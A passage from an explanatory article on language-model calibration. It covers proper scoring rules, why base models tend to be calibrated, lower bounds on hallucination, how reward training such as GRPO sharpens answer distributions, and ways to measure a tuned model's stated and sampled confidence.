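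Local loss optimality is a much weaker condition than being the best possible model. Even an inaccurate model can satisfy it if its confidence is correspondingly low. The gain from correcting a model also shrinks with roughly the square of the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Correcting a model that is 61% confident but right 60% of the time would reduce its loss by only 0.0002 nats per question, so training corrects small errors only weakly. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the equivalence, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if it is close to local loss optimality.

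### Spreading the correction over tokens

A network produces text one token at a time and can't directly set the probability of a whole answer, so it would have to apply the correction through its next-token probabilities. For each possible next token, let g be the chance that an answer continuing with that token ends up as the top answer. The network would have to multiply the token's probability by 1 + (eᵗ − 1)g, which is 1 − 0.357g in the example, and then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

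Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the model has 70% on Canberra, and each city's name is a single token.

| First token | Probability | Chance of ending in "Canberra" | Multiplier | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.40 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.343 |
| "It's" | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.786 | 0.524 |
| "Sydney" | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.133 |

After "It's", the same rule lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 0.60 to 0.49. Canberra's total probability is now 0.343 + 0.524 × 0.491 = 0.60, as intended.

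To make this correction, the network needs to compute its overall confidence of 70% before it writes anything, because a different confidence would require a different factor. It also needs to compute how each token would change the chance that its final answer is Canberra. It can do both without having learned that Canberra is the capital, as long as it can predict what it is likely to say. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that a base model should be calibrated on questions where it can predict its own answer distribution before it starts to write.

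Not every link in this argument has a proof.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated if and only if no tilt lowers its loss | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no improvement that the model could easily learn | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker result |
| If a model can predict its own answers, the tilts are easy to learn | Proved only that a small added circuit could compute them |
| Base models that can predict their own answers are calibrated | Conjectured from the steps above and tested by experiment |

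The weaker result in the second row comes from Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues. Roughly, they showed that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then those corrections can't lower the loss of the best slightly larger network. Real training doesn't search thoroughly enough to guarantee finding that network. The assumption is still plausible because it requires only that months of training to reduce the loss haven't missed an obvious way to reduce it further.

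The argument also assumes that the test questions resemble the pretraining text, where the loss was low. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the argument to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the usual answer in the text is often wrong. To be calibrated on each of several subjects, a model also has to be able to tell them apart. A model that is overconfident by 10 points in chemistry and underconfident by 10 points in history could look calibrated on a mixture of the two. These errors would be easy to correct only if the network could recognise which kind of question it was answering.

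Finally, the argument covers only the top answer, as the usual ECE does. Calibrating the whole answer distribution could require a different correction for every possible set of probabilities, and Nakkiran and colleagues consider that too many corrections to learn from data.

### Any proper loss gives the same incentive

The log score is proper and local, but calibration depends on the fact that it is proper. If the model that is 70% confident and 60% right lowered its confidence to 60%, its average Brier score for being right or wrong would also improve, from −0.500 to −0.480. Under the linear score, which is local but not proper, the model could easily improve its score by becoming more confident.

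Nakkiran and colleagues prove that calibration and local loss optimality are equivalent for any proper loss. The form of the correction depends on the loss; under the Brier score, for example, it adds or subtracts probability, whereas the tilt multiplies it. But they show how to compute the correction token by token only for cross-entropy, and the models they test were trained with cross-entropy. It is therefore unknown whether a language model pretrained with another proper loss would pass as easily, though the theory gives no reason to expect it to fail.

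### More than 650 evaluations

To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, among others, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets:

- GSM8K, which contains primary-school word problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level mathematics
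- TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions
- SimpleQA, factual questions selected because earlier OpenAI models found them hard

They asked for answers as a single word or phrase, as a full sentence, or, in mathematics, after step-by-step reasoning. For each question they drew 50 samples at temperature 1. They measured calibration with a smoothed form of ECE, which avoids the jumps that occur when an answer's confidence crosses a bin boundary.

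Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Models that got few questions right had calibration errors as low as those of models that got many right, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. A small model passes because its answers vary widely on questions it can't get right. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that larger base models were better calibrated, so the result may depend on the kind of test.

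Image classifiers, which also learn from cross-entropy, are often overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this difference from language models to when developers stop training. Language model developers watch the loss on text held back from training and stop before it starts to rise. Classifier developers care about accuracy, which can keep improving while the loss on new images gets worse. Training on a proper loss helps keep a model calibrated only while the loss on new data is still falling.

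Models trained further for use as assistants were often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. The clearest evidence comes from three versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and a version that was then trained with direct preference optimization. This last method raises the probability of the reply people preferred in a pair relative to the one they rejected, and its loss is not proper. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions, both trained with the log score, were better calibrated.

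This comparison covers a single family of models, but it separates the effect of the loss from the effect of turning a model into an assistant. In the conference version of their paper, Nakkiran and colleagues blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, where they had named reinforcement learning in the preprint. The Mistral comparison supports the narrower view that the choice of loss matters. The theory provides no guarantee of calibration under other objectives, but explaining why rewards push models towards overconfidence requires a separate argument.

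### When a model can't predict its own answer

Step-by-step reasoning lets a model reach answers it couldn't have given immediately, so the model can't predict its answer distribution from the question alone, and the theory no longer predicts calibration. Base models that were calibrated on mathematics when they answered directly became underconfident when they reasoned first.

Suppose 30 of 50 solutions to a word problem reach the correct number, and the other 20 contain slips that lead to many different wrong numbers. The correct answer is by far the most common, with a share of 60%. If most problems go this way, the most common answer is right nearly every time, even though its share is far below 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this pattern on GSM8K. The share is then a fair estimate of how often a single solution is right, but it greatly underestimates how often the most common answer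 is right. Tuned models that reasoned before answering were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the self-prediction condition directly. They sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K question from Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. They then trained a small set of added weights to produce the model's own eventual answer, right or wrong, without reasoning first. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual answer distributions measures how hard it is for the model to predict its own answers.

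Across five sizes and three answer styles, larger gaps went with larger calibration errors. Most of the cases where both were large involved step-by-step reasoning, so the correlation partly repeats the earlier finding. The one exception is more informative because it involved no reasoning. When the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, answered in full sentences, it had trouble predicting its own answers and was also poorly calibrated. Fifteen data points from one model family and one dataset are not much evidence, but if the relationship holds more widely, a developer could predict whether a base model is calibrated without knowing any correct answers.

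### Facts that appear only once

A base model can pass the calibration test and still regularly produce falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that this is unavoidable for some kinds of fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". The extension later appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

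The theorem concerns facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. It assumes the training text has no errors. Roughly, the share of false answers from a calibrated model is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

This may seem odd, since a model could memorise a fact that it had seen once. The errors actually come from facts that the model has never seen, and the share of facts seen once is an estimate of how common those are. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953, a year after proposing the log score. Suppose the training text contains N mentions of birthdays, and each mention has a probability q of being about a particular person. That person appears exactly once with probability Nq(1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding this up over all people and dividing by N gives the expected share of mentions that are one-offs:

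the sum of q(1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹

The probability that the next mention is about someone who hasn't appeared yet is

the sum of q(1 − q)ᴺ

Corresponding terms in the two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − q, which is very close to 1 for anyone mentioned rarely. We can also see this by removing one mention from the pile at random and treating it as if it had just arrived. The person it names is absent from the rest of the pile exactly when it was the only mention of that person.

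Suppose the training text contains 100 million mentions of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person, perhaps in an obituary. If users ask about people as often as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. On these questions, the model can do no better than give each of 365 dates an equal probability. It will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so about 20% of all its answers will be false. It is still perfectly calibrated on these questions, because it gives each date a probability of 1/365 and is right once in 365 times.

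Kalai and colleagues use a memorising model of this kind to show that their lower bound is nearly the best possible. The exact bound subtracts small terms for the number of possible dates and for chance variation in the data. With these numbers, a calibrated model must be wrong at least 18.0% of the time, while the memorising model is wrong at most 20.1% of the time, each with a probability of at least 99%. The term for chance variation shrinks slowly as the training set grows, so the lower bound is uninformative for a training set of only a few thousand facts.

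Kalai and colleagues derive the bound by comparing two tasks, generating true statements and recognising them. They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and test it on an equal mixture of true statements and random errors. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. For the 20% of mentions about unseen people, no classifier can do better than guessing, so it gets half wrong, or 10% of the total. Doubling this gives a lower bound of about 20% on the model's rate of false statements, the same figure as before.

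The proof needs calibration because a model could otherwise avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything. Such a model would be a very poor predictor of text that usually gives a date. The proof uses a weaker form of calibration than the sampling test. It considers only the statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and requires the model to produce them as often as they occur in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues justify it with the same kind of argument as Nakkiran and colleagues: if the two rates differed, scaling the probability of all those statements by a single factor would lower the cross-entropy loss.

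Base models rarely get a country's capital wrong, and the bound allows for that because almost every capital appears more than once in the training text. But the bound is only a minimum, so models can also make mistakes about facts that the text repeats often. For example, language models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real publications tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores this information poorly despite the repetition.

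"Why Language Models Hallucinate" illustrates this second source of error with an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the model sees only "out of", so it can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should come next. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. It would still be perfectly calibrated if it gave each ending a probability of 50%.

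Calibration therefore doesn't make a model truthful, or even knowledgeable. Kalai and colleagues note that a model can satisfy their condition without any knowledge of the language, by giving every possible text the same probability. A truthful model, however, may have to fail it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that false answers are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But a model that says "I don't know" about every obscure birthday abstains more often than its training text does, so it no longer predicts that text well. Developers have to teach models to abstain after pretraining, and the standard benchmarks discourage it by giving no credit for abstaining. Without that training, a base model picks one of the 365 dates and states it as plainly as it would state Einstein's birthday. Its uncertainty shows only in the probabilities, or in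 the different date it gives when asked again.

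## Why training on rewards distorts the probabilities

A base model that has never seen a person's birthday spreads its probability over many dates. Reward training gives it a reason to settle on one. Suppose a policy gives output y the probability π(y), and that output earns the reward R(y). The average reward is then

the sum of π(y) R(y) over all outputs

The average reward is the sum of each output's probability times its fixed reward, so it is linear in the probabilities. As with the linear score, moving probability from a worse output to a better one always raises the average, so the optimal policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward. If three replies have rewards of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5, the optimal policy always gives the first, even though the second is nearly as good.

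Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible output, the optimal model would still repeat its best reply.

With a right/wrong reward, many outputs can tie for the highest reward, so the reward gives no incentive to keep producing a variety of them. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, use linear programming to argue that every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single output, but the theorem they rely on guarantees only that at least one such policy exists. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that any policy that produces only correct outputs earns the full reward, whether it repeats one solution or varies among thousands.

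### Questions the model can't tell apart

Putting all the probability on the correct answer to a single question is harmless, because that also maximizes the log score. Training on rewards conflicts with the log score when a model can't distinguish between questions that have different answers.

Suppose a set of word problems all look alike to the model. The usual method gives the correct answer, A, for 60% of them. Another 30% contain a catch that makes the answer B, and in the remaining 10% a different catch makes it C. The model has to use the same answer distribution q for all of them, so its average reward is

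0.6 q(A) + 0.3 q(B) + 0.1 q(C)

This is the expected linear score from the weather example. It is highest at (1, 0, 0) rather than at the honest distribution, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so a model trained to the optimum would assign 100% probability to an answer that is right 60% of the time.

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, also points out that once the model never answers B, it gets no more rewards for B, so it can't learn from them if it later becomes able to spot the catch. Under the honest distribution, A would still be the most common answer, and a majority vote over many samples would be just as accurate.

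### Other objectives that depend only on the correct answer

Developers also use objectives other than plain average reward, many of which still depend only on the probability of the correct answer and so are local scores. By the uniqueness theorem, when there are three or more possible answers, a local score is either the log score or improper. The power family is one example of this, and pass@k is another.

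Pass@2 is the chance that at least one of two samples is correct, which is 1 − (1 − q)² when the correct answer has probability q. Extra probability on an answer helps only if that answer is correct and the other sample missed it, so the gain is proportional to 0.6(1 − q(A)) for A and 0.3(1 − q(B)) for B. Both expressions equal 0.2 when q(A) = 2/3 and q(B) = 1/3. The corresponding value for C is at most 0.1, so C gets no probability. The best distribution is therefore (2/3, 1/3, 0), with an expected pass@2 of 0.700, compared with 0.676 for the honest distribution.

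With only two possible answers, pass@2 is strictly proper. Its formula is 2q − q², which Aczel and Ostrowski used as their two-outcome counterexample.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the dominant method for training on right/wrong rewards, samples a group of outputs for each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If p is the probability of a correct answer, that standard deviation is about √(p(1 − p)). According to Fan, dividing by it amounts on average to maximising 2 arcsin √p instead of p.

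Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, try to get closer to the log score. They start from the series

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k samples all fail, so ordinary reward training keeps only the first term. The paper's method, MaxRL, averages the training signal over the successful samples instead of all samples. This provably adds further terms of the series. In the practical version, the number of terms is one fewer than the number of samples, so with eight samples the model trains on the first seven terms.

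With beliefs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these objectives have the following optima.

| Objective | Best answer distribution (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| Average reward (pass@1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| GRPO | (1, 0, 0) |
| pass@2 | (0.667, 0.333, 0) |
| pass@4 | (0.509, 0.382, 0.109) |
| pass@16 | (0.370, 0.340, 0.290) |
| MaxRL, 8 samples | (0.682, 0.318, 0) |
| MaxRL, 16 samples | (0.623, 0.310, 0.067) |
| Log score | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) |

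Reward training can also make a model look underconfident. A model trained for pass@16, where only one of 16 attempts has to be right, would look underconfident because it does better by spreading its attempts across many answers. MaxRL approaches the honest distribution as the number of samples grows, but Fan proves that at any finite group size it drives the probability of sufficiently rare answers to zero. Keeping an answer that is right 1% of the time takes on the order of 100 samples per question.

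GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards can make a model miscalibrated even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to state the probability that disturbing a given gene would strongly affect a cell, and used the log score of that probability as the reward. The expected calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without the division.

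Suppose the effect has an 80% chance of occurring and the group's stated probabilities cluster around 80%. The log score is four times as sensitive to the stated probability when the effect doesn't occur as when it does, which offsets the effect occurring four times as often as not. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two sensitivities equal. Overstating the probability then raises the reward in 80% of cases and lowers it by the same amount in the other 20%, so the stated probability rises towards 100%.

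### The part of the reward that ignores the right answer

Fan splits pass@1 into two parts. Write the Brier score as 2q(correct) minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all answers, which is the earlier definition plus 1. Then

pass@1 = ½ Brier + ½ (the sum of q(a)² over all answers a)

The squares cancel, leaving q(correct). For the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the squares add up to 0.46.

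| Correct answer | Half the Brier score | Half the sum of squares | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| C | −0.13 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The third column is the same in every row because the sum of squares doesn't depend on which answer is correct. That sum is the probability that two independent samples agree. It is the sharpening part of the objective because it rises whenever the model concentrates on fewer answers, right or wrong.

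Fan argues that this split is unique, up to a constant, if the first part must be strictly proper and the second must not depend on the correct answer. Without uniqueness, the split would mean little, because any formula can be split by subtracting a term and adding it back.

Fan extends the result to any objective f that depends only on the probability of the correct answer and rises with it. The part that ignores the correct answer gives each sampled answer a reward of t f′(t), where t is the answer's current probability. The uniqueness proof showed that t f′(t) must be constant for a proper local score.

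| Objective | t f′(t) | Effect of the part that ignores the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | t | Favours common answers |
| GRPO | √(t/(1 − t)) | Favours them more strongly, without limit as t approaches 1 |
| pass@k | kt(1 − t)ᵏ⁻¹ | Favours more common answers up to t = 1/k, then less common ones |
| MaxRL, G samples | 1 − (1 − t)ᴳ⁻¹ | Nearly equal for common answers, but lower for rare ones |
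| Log score | 1 | None |

The sharpening part doesn't make training favour a wrong answer on the question being trained on. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.15, one wrong answer 0.50, and seven others 0.05 each. Relative to the average, the sharpening part gives the 0.50 answer +0.21 and the correct one −0.14. The Brier part gives the 0.50 answer −0.36 and the correct one +0.99. The totals are −0.15 and +0.85, so training on this question alone would still fix the mistake.

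Fan attributes the harm to all questions sharing the same network weights. On most questions that a model sometimes gets right, its most common answer is already correct. Updates from those questions train the model to put more probability on its most common answer, and it then does the same on questions where that answer is wrong.

Fan tested this in small simulations on questions where the correct answer started out in the minority. When the model had no way to tell the questions apart, GRPO pushed the correct answer's probability below 1% on all of them. When the distinguishing features were easy to learn, this happened on only 9%. When the model learned those features a tenth as fast as the general habit, it happened on 21%. Fan leaves open which of the last two cases large models resemble.

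### Which errors GRPO removed

Fan also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 150 steps and tested it on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. The model's errors in single samples at temperature 1 fall into four layers, according to what would remove them.

| What would remove the error | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the temperature to 0.6 | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| Also taking a majority vote over 16 answers | 16.5% | 11.1% |
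| Picking out a correct answer among the 16 | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| None of these, because all 16 answers are wrong | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Total error rate | 61.2% | 48.6% |

All of the improvement is in the first two layers, which a user could have reduced without knowing any correct answers. The third layer grew by 1.2 points, which fits Fan's theory but is only six problems out of 500, in a single run of a small model. On a harder set of competition problems, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell from 56.7% to 53.7%.

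Other models improved for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 rose from 9.4% to 63.4% in 25 training steps, mostly because the model stopped repeating the question. Direct measurements of confidence also suggest sharpening. Ma and colleagues found that GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

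Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting point. The objective becomes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy π from the starting model π₀. This divergence is how much lower π₀'s expected log score is than π's own when both forecast π's outputs. The constant β sets how much reward the developer will give up to keep π close to π₀.

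The optimum follows from the same kind of argument as before. A little extra probability on output y gains R(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)], apart from a constant. At the optimum, this must be the same for every output, so

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation. No output's probability falls to zero, because the gain from raising it again would become infinite.

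Suppose the starting model in the word-problem example is calibrated, with beliefs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Since the model can't tell the problems apart, each answer's expected reward is its chance of being right, which is also 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1. With β = 0.1, the three weights are 0.6e⁶, 0.3e³ and 0.1e¹. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the fourth row below.

| β | Best answer distribution (A, B, C) |
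|---|---|
| Very large | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) |
| 1 | (0.680, 0.252, 0.069) |
| 0.3 | (0.823, 0.151, 0.026) |
| 0.1 | (0.975, 0.024, 0.001) |
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) |

The penalty slows the collapse, but every finite β leaves the model more confident in A than it should be. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that the pressure to collapse comes from the average reward, and that the penalty only opposes it.

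### Is this Bayesian updating?

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(R/β) is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes the reward as specifying the log-likelihood.

The mathematics is right, but whether the result is a justified belief depends on what the reward measures. If new evidence were twice as likely under A as under B, a developer could add β ln 2 to A's reward, and the penalised optimum would shift the odds exactly as Bayes' rule requires. But for Korbak and colleagues, the "evidence" is the assumption that the model is optimal for the reward. That assumption expresses what the developer wants, which may have no bearing on which answer is true. In the word problems, A has the highest reward because it is right 60% of the time, and the starting model's probabilities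 already reflected that. Training counts the same information twice and raises the odds of A over B from 2 to 1 to about 40 to 1.

The Bayesian reading helps more to explain what happens to variety. Suppose a model has five possible outputs for one question. Three are correct, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two are wrong, with 0.25 each. The penalty multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0), which is the starting model conditioned on being correct. Dymetman shows that, of all the distributions that produce only correct outputs, this is the closest to the starting model. The reward alone scores all those distributions equally, but the penalty selects one that keeps all three correct outputs.

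But a real network may be unable to represent that distribution, and then a small β can cause the collapse again. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates for this example. One is right 93% of the time and keeps the three correct outputs in proportion. The other is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. The penalised objective scores the first higher when β is above about 0.064 and the second higher when β is below that.

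In practice, the penalty may matter less than the theory suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that using an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. Dymetman notes that some researchers now advocate dropping the penalty when training models to reason at length.

### Supervised fine-tuning changes the target

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the log score, which is proper, so none of these arguments applies to it. It differs from pretraining in the text it uses. The best possible model matches how the people who wrote the examples would reply, and those people may know things that the model hasn't learned.

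If the writers look up every birthday they are asked about, they never write "I don't know", so the best forecast of their replies gives that phrase a probability of zero. A model with no information about the date should still predict that a date comes next. It can remain calibrated about which date the writer will give while learning to give a date whenever somebody asks.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested whether such examples cause false statements. They broke the replies in a fine-tuning set into claims and questioned the base model, Qwen3-4B, to see which it could recall. They then made three versions of the set with different shares of known claims. Each version had the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They asked the tuned models for biographies of 500 people.

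| Factual claims in training that the model already knew | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The first and third models were trained on the same number of refusals, yet the first refused more than 50 times as often. A likely reason is that its examples contained a learnable pattern, with answers about things it knew and refusals mostly about things it didn't. By refusing more, it also made fewer true statements overall. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with the share of known claims, since the second and third models were about equally accurate. The versions also differed in the number of claims per answer, which Becker and colleagues did not control.

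Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also damage what a model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) that models learn such facts slowly, and that their tendency to state falsehoods rises linearly as they learn them. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts the model had known beforehand peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Accuracy didn't fall when they left out the unknown facts.

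Results from Kaplan and colleagues suggest that new facts interfere with a model's stored facts about similar names. They taught models invented facts about which country a place is in, using either realistic names such as "Bergadena" or random codes. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points and the codes by no more than 4. They doubt that the model is just copying a habit of answering, because then the names and codes should have lowered accuracy equally.

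The two explanations are compatible because they concern different errors. Kaplan and colleagues counted wrong answers to questions the model had previously got right. Their test can't show whether a model has also learned to answer questions it never knew the answer to, which Becker and colleagues measured through refusals.

### Propensities to act

After supervised fine-tuning, a model's probabilities are still forecasts, but of what a demonstrator would write. After reward training, they are the model's own tendencies to act. A probability of 0.975 on A means the model will answer A in 97.5% of samples, and training produced that probability because that policy earned the most reward after the penalty.

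Wagner and Abend illustrate the difference with two models asked for the economist Mark Bils's date of birth. One states a date, and the other gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. They argue that if both models aim to be accurate, both should give that date every time, since no other date is more likely to be right. Both would then give the date the same probability, even though one model is much less certain. Wagner and Abend conclude that calling the gap between such probabilities and accuracy a calibration failure is a "category error".

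That is a fair account of the goal of reward training, but a user who could read uncertainty from the base model can no longer do so. In the penalised example, a belief of 60% in the leading answer became a probability of 97.5%. With the same β, a belief of 90%, with 5% on each of the other two answers, becomes 99.998%. The stronger belief still gets the higher probability, but both probabilities suggest near-certainty. Without the penalty, both would be 100%.

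## Examining a tuned model and recovering its uncertainty without retraining

A tuned model that gives the same date in every sample may know the date, or reward training may have taught it to settle on one. Its answer distribution looks the same either way, but comparing that distribution with other signs of the model's uncertainty can help distinguish the two cases. Several methods also recover part of the uncertainty lost in tuning without changing the model's weights.

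### Three readings of one model

A researcher can read the token probabilities of an answer, estimate the answer distribution by sampling many replies, or ask the model how confident it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Most users see only the model's text, so they depend on its stated confidence.

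When a model answers in a word or two, its token probabilities should match its answer distribution, because sampling at temperature 1 draws from those probabilities. The two can differ when the model reasons first. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions to a problem arrive at 12 and 40% arrive at 15, and the final token has a probability close to 1 in every solution. For a reply of 12, that probability is far above the 60% of solutions that give this answer, because it is conditional on the preceding reasoning, which may be wrong.

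A gap between the answer distribution and stated confidence is more revealing.

| Share of samples with the top answer | Average stated confidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60% | Training sharpened the answers, but the stated number may still reflect some doubt |
| 60% | 95% | The stated number is too high |
| 98% | 98% | The model knows the answer, or training distorted both readings |
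| 60% | 60% | The uncertainty may be honest |

The diagnosis in the second row doesn't require knowing the right answer. If no answer appears in more than 60% of the replies, at most 60% of them can be right, so an average stated confidence of 95% is at least 35 points too high. The other rows require a check against correct answers, because a model can repeat a common misconception consistently and confidently.

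Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, cite the case of a model that has been told a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The model states that figure correctly if asked, but the token probabilities it uses to simulate a flip don't match it. Anyone who estimated the model's belief about this coin by sampling flips instead of asking it would therefore get the wrong number.

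### Measurements before and after tuning

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), a variant of the token reading. The researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the token "true". That year Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans showed that a model could learn to write well-calibrated probabilities in words. OpenAI then showed in its GPT-4 report that reinforcement learning from human feedback had harmed the model's calibration.

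*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) compared ways of reading confidence from GPT and Claude models tuned on human feedback. It found that the models' stated confidence was generally better calibrated than their token probabilities, though this varied by model. Claude 1 had relatively good token probabilities but was worse than the GPT models at stating its confidence. Claude 2 had weaker token probabilities and consistently did better when stating its confidence.

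*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. It also tested the tuned models with and without the chat format, the markup that separates a user's messages from the model's replies. Averaging its results over the six models gives the following ECEs, which cover all four options, not just the one the model gave the highest probability.

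| Reading | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option's letter | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Stated in words, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Tuning caused most of the deterioration, and the chat format added a little, but accuracy rose by about five points in total.

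Stated confidence looks much worse here than in *Just Ask for Calibration*, partly because the test is harsher. The letter probabilities must add up to 1, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for stated confidence in each option separately, including the three wrong ones. A model that states high confidence in any option it is shown therefore does very badly. When the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, the four confidences added up to between about 200% and 315% on average, depending on how the question was asked.

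### Its own answer or the user's

The same study tested whether a model is more confident in an answer when the answer appears to be its own. The researchers placed an identical answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was higher for the model's "own" answers by 16 points when measured with P(True), 18 points when stated as a percentage and 27 points when expressed in words. In a smaller check on GPT-5.2, the gaps were 8, 11 and 22 points. If the models had mainly been flattering the user, they would have expressed more confidence in the user's answers.

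The suggested remedy is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. This improved calibration on MMLU, mathematics problems and open questions. However, three of every four answers in the main test were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence on every answer would have improved calibration. The study also found no clear separation between the confidence given to correct and incorrect answers. The remedy therefore reduces overconfidence, but there is less evidence that it helps a user tell correct answers from wrong ones.

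### Rewording the question

Researchers measure that second ability with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random confidences give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every confidence would leave the AUROC unchanged, so a model can rank its answers well even if all its probabilities are wrong.

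In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew twelve replies per question from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, using either one wording of the question or several paraphrases. They measured uncertainty by how much the replies varied in meaning. They describe their results as calibration, but they report AUROCs.

| Model | Questions | Twelve replies to one wording | Two replies to each of six wordings |
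|---|---|---|---|
| Base | TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Chat | TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Base | Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Chat | Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Paraphrases added almost nothing for the base model. The chat model ranked its answers less well without them, and adding them closed about half the gap with the base model. A likely reason is that the chat model tends to repeat one answer to a given wording even when a different wording would produce another. Someone who can only sample from a tuned model should therefore use several phrasings.

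### Recent commercial models

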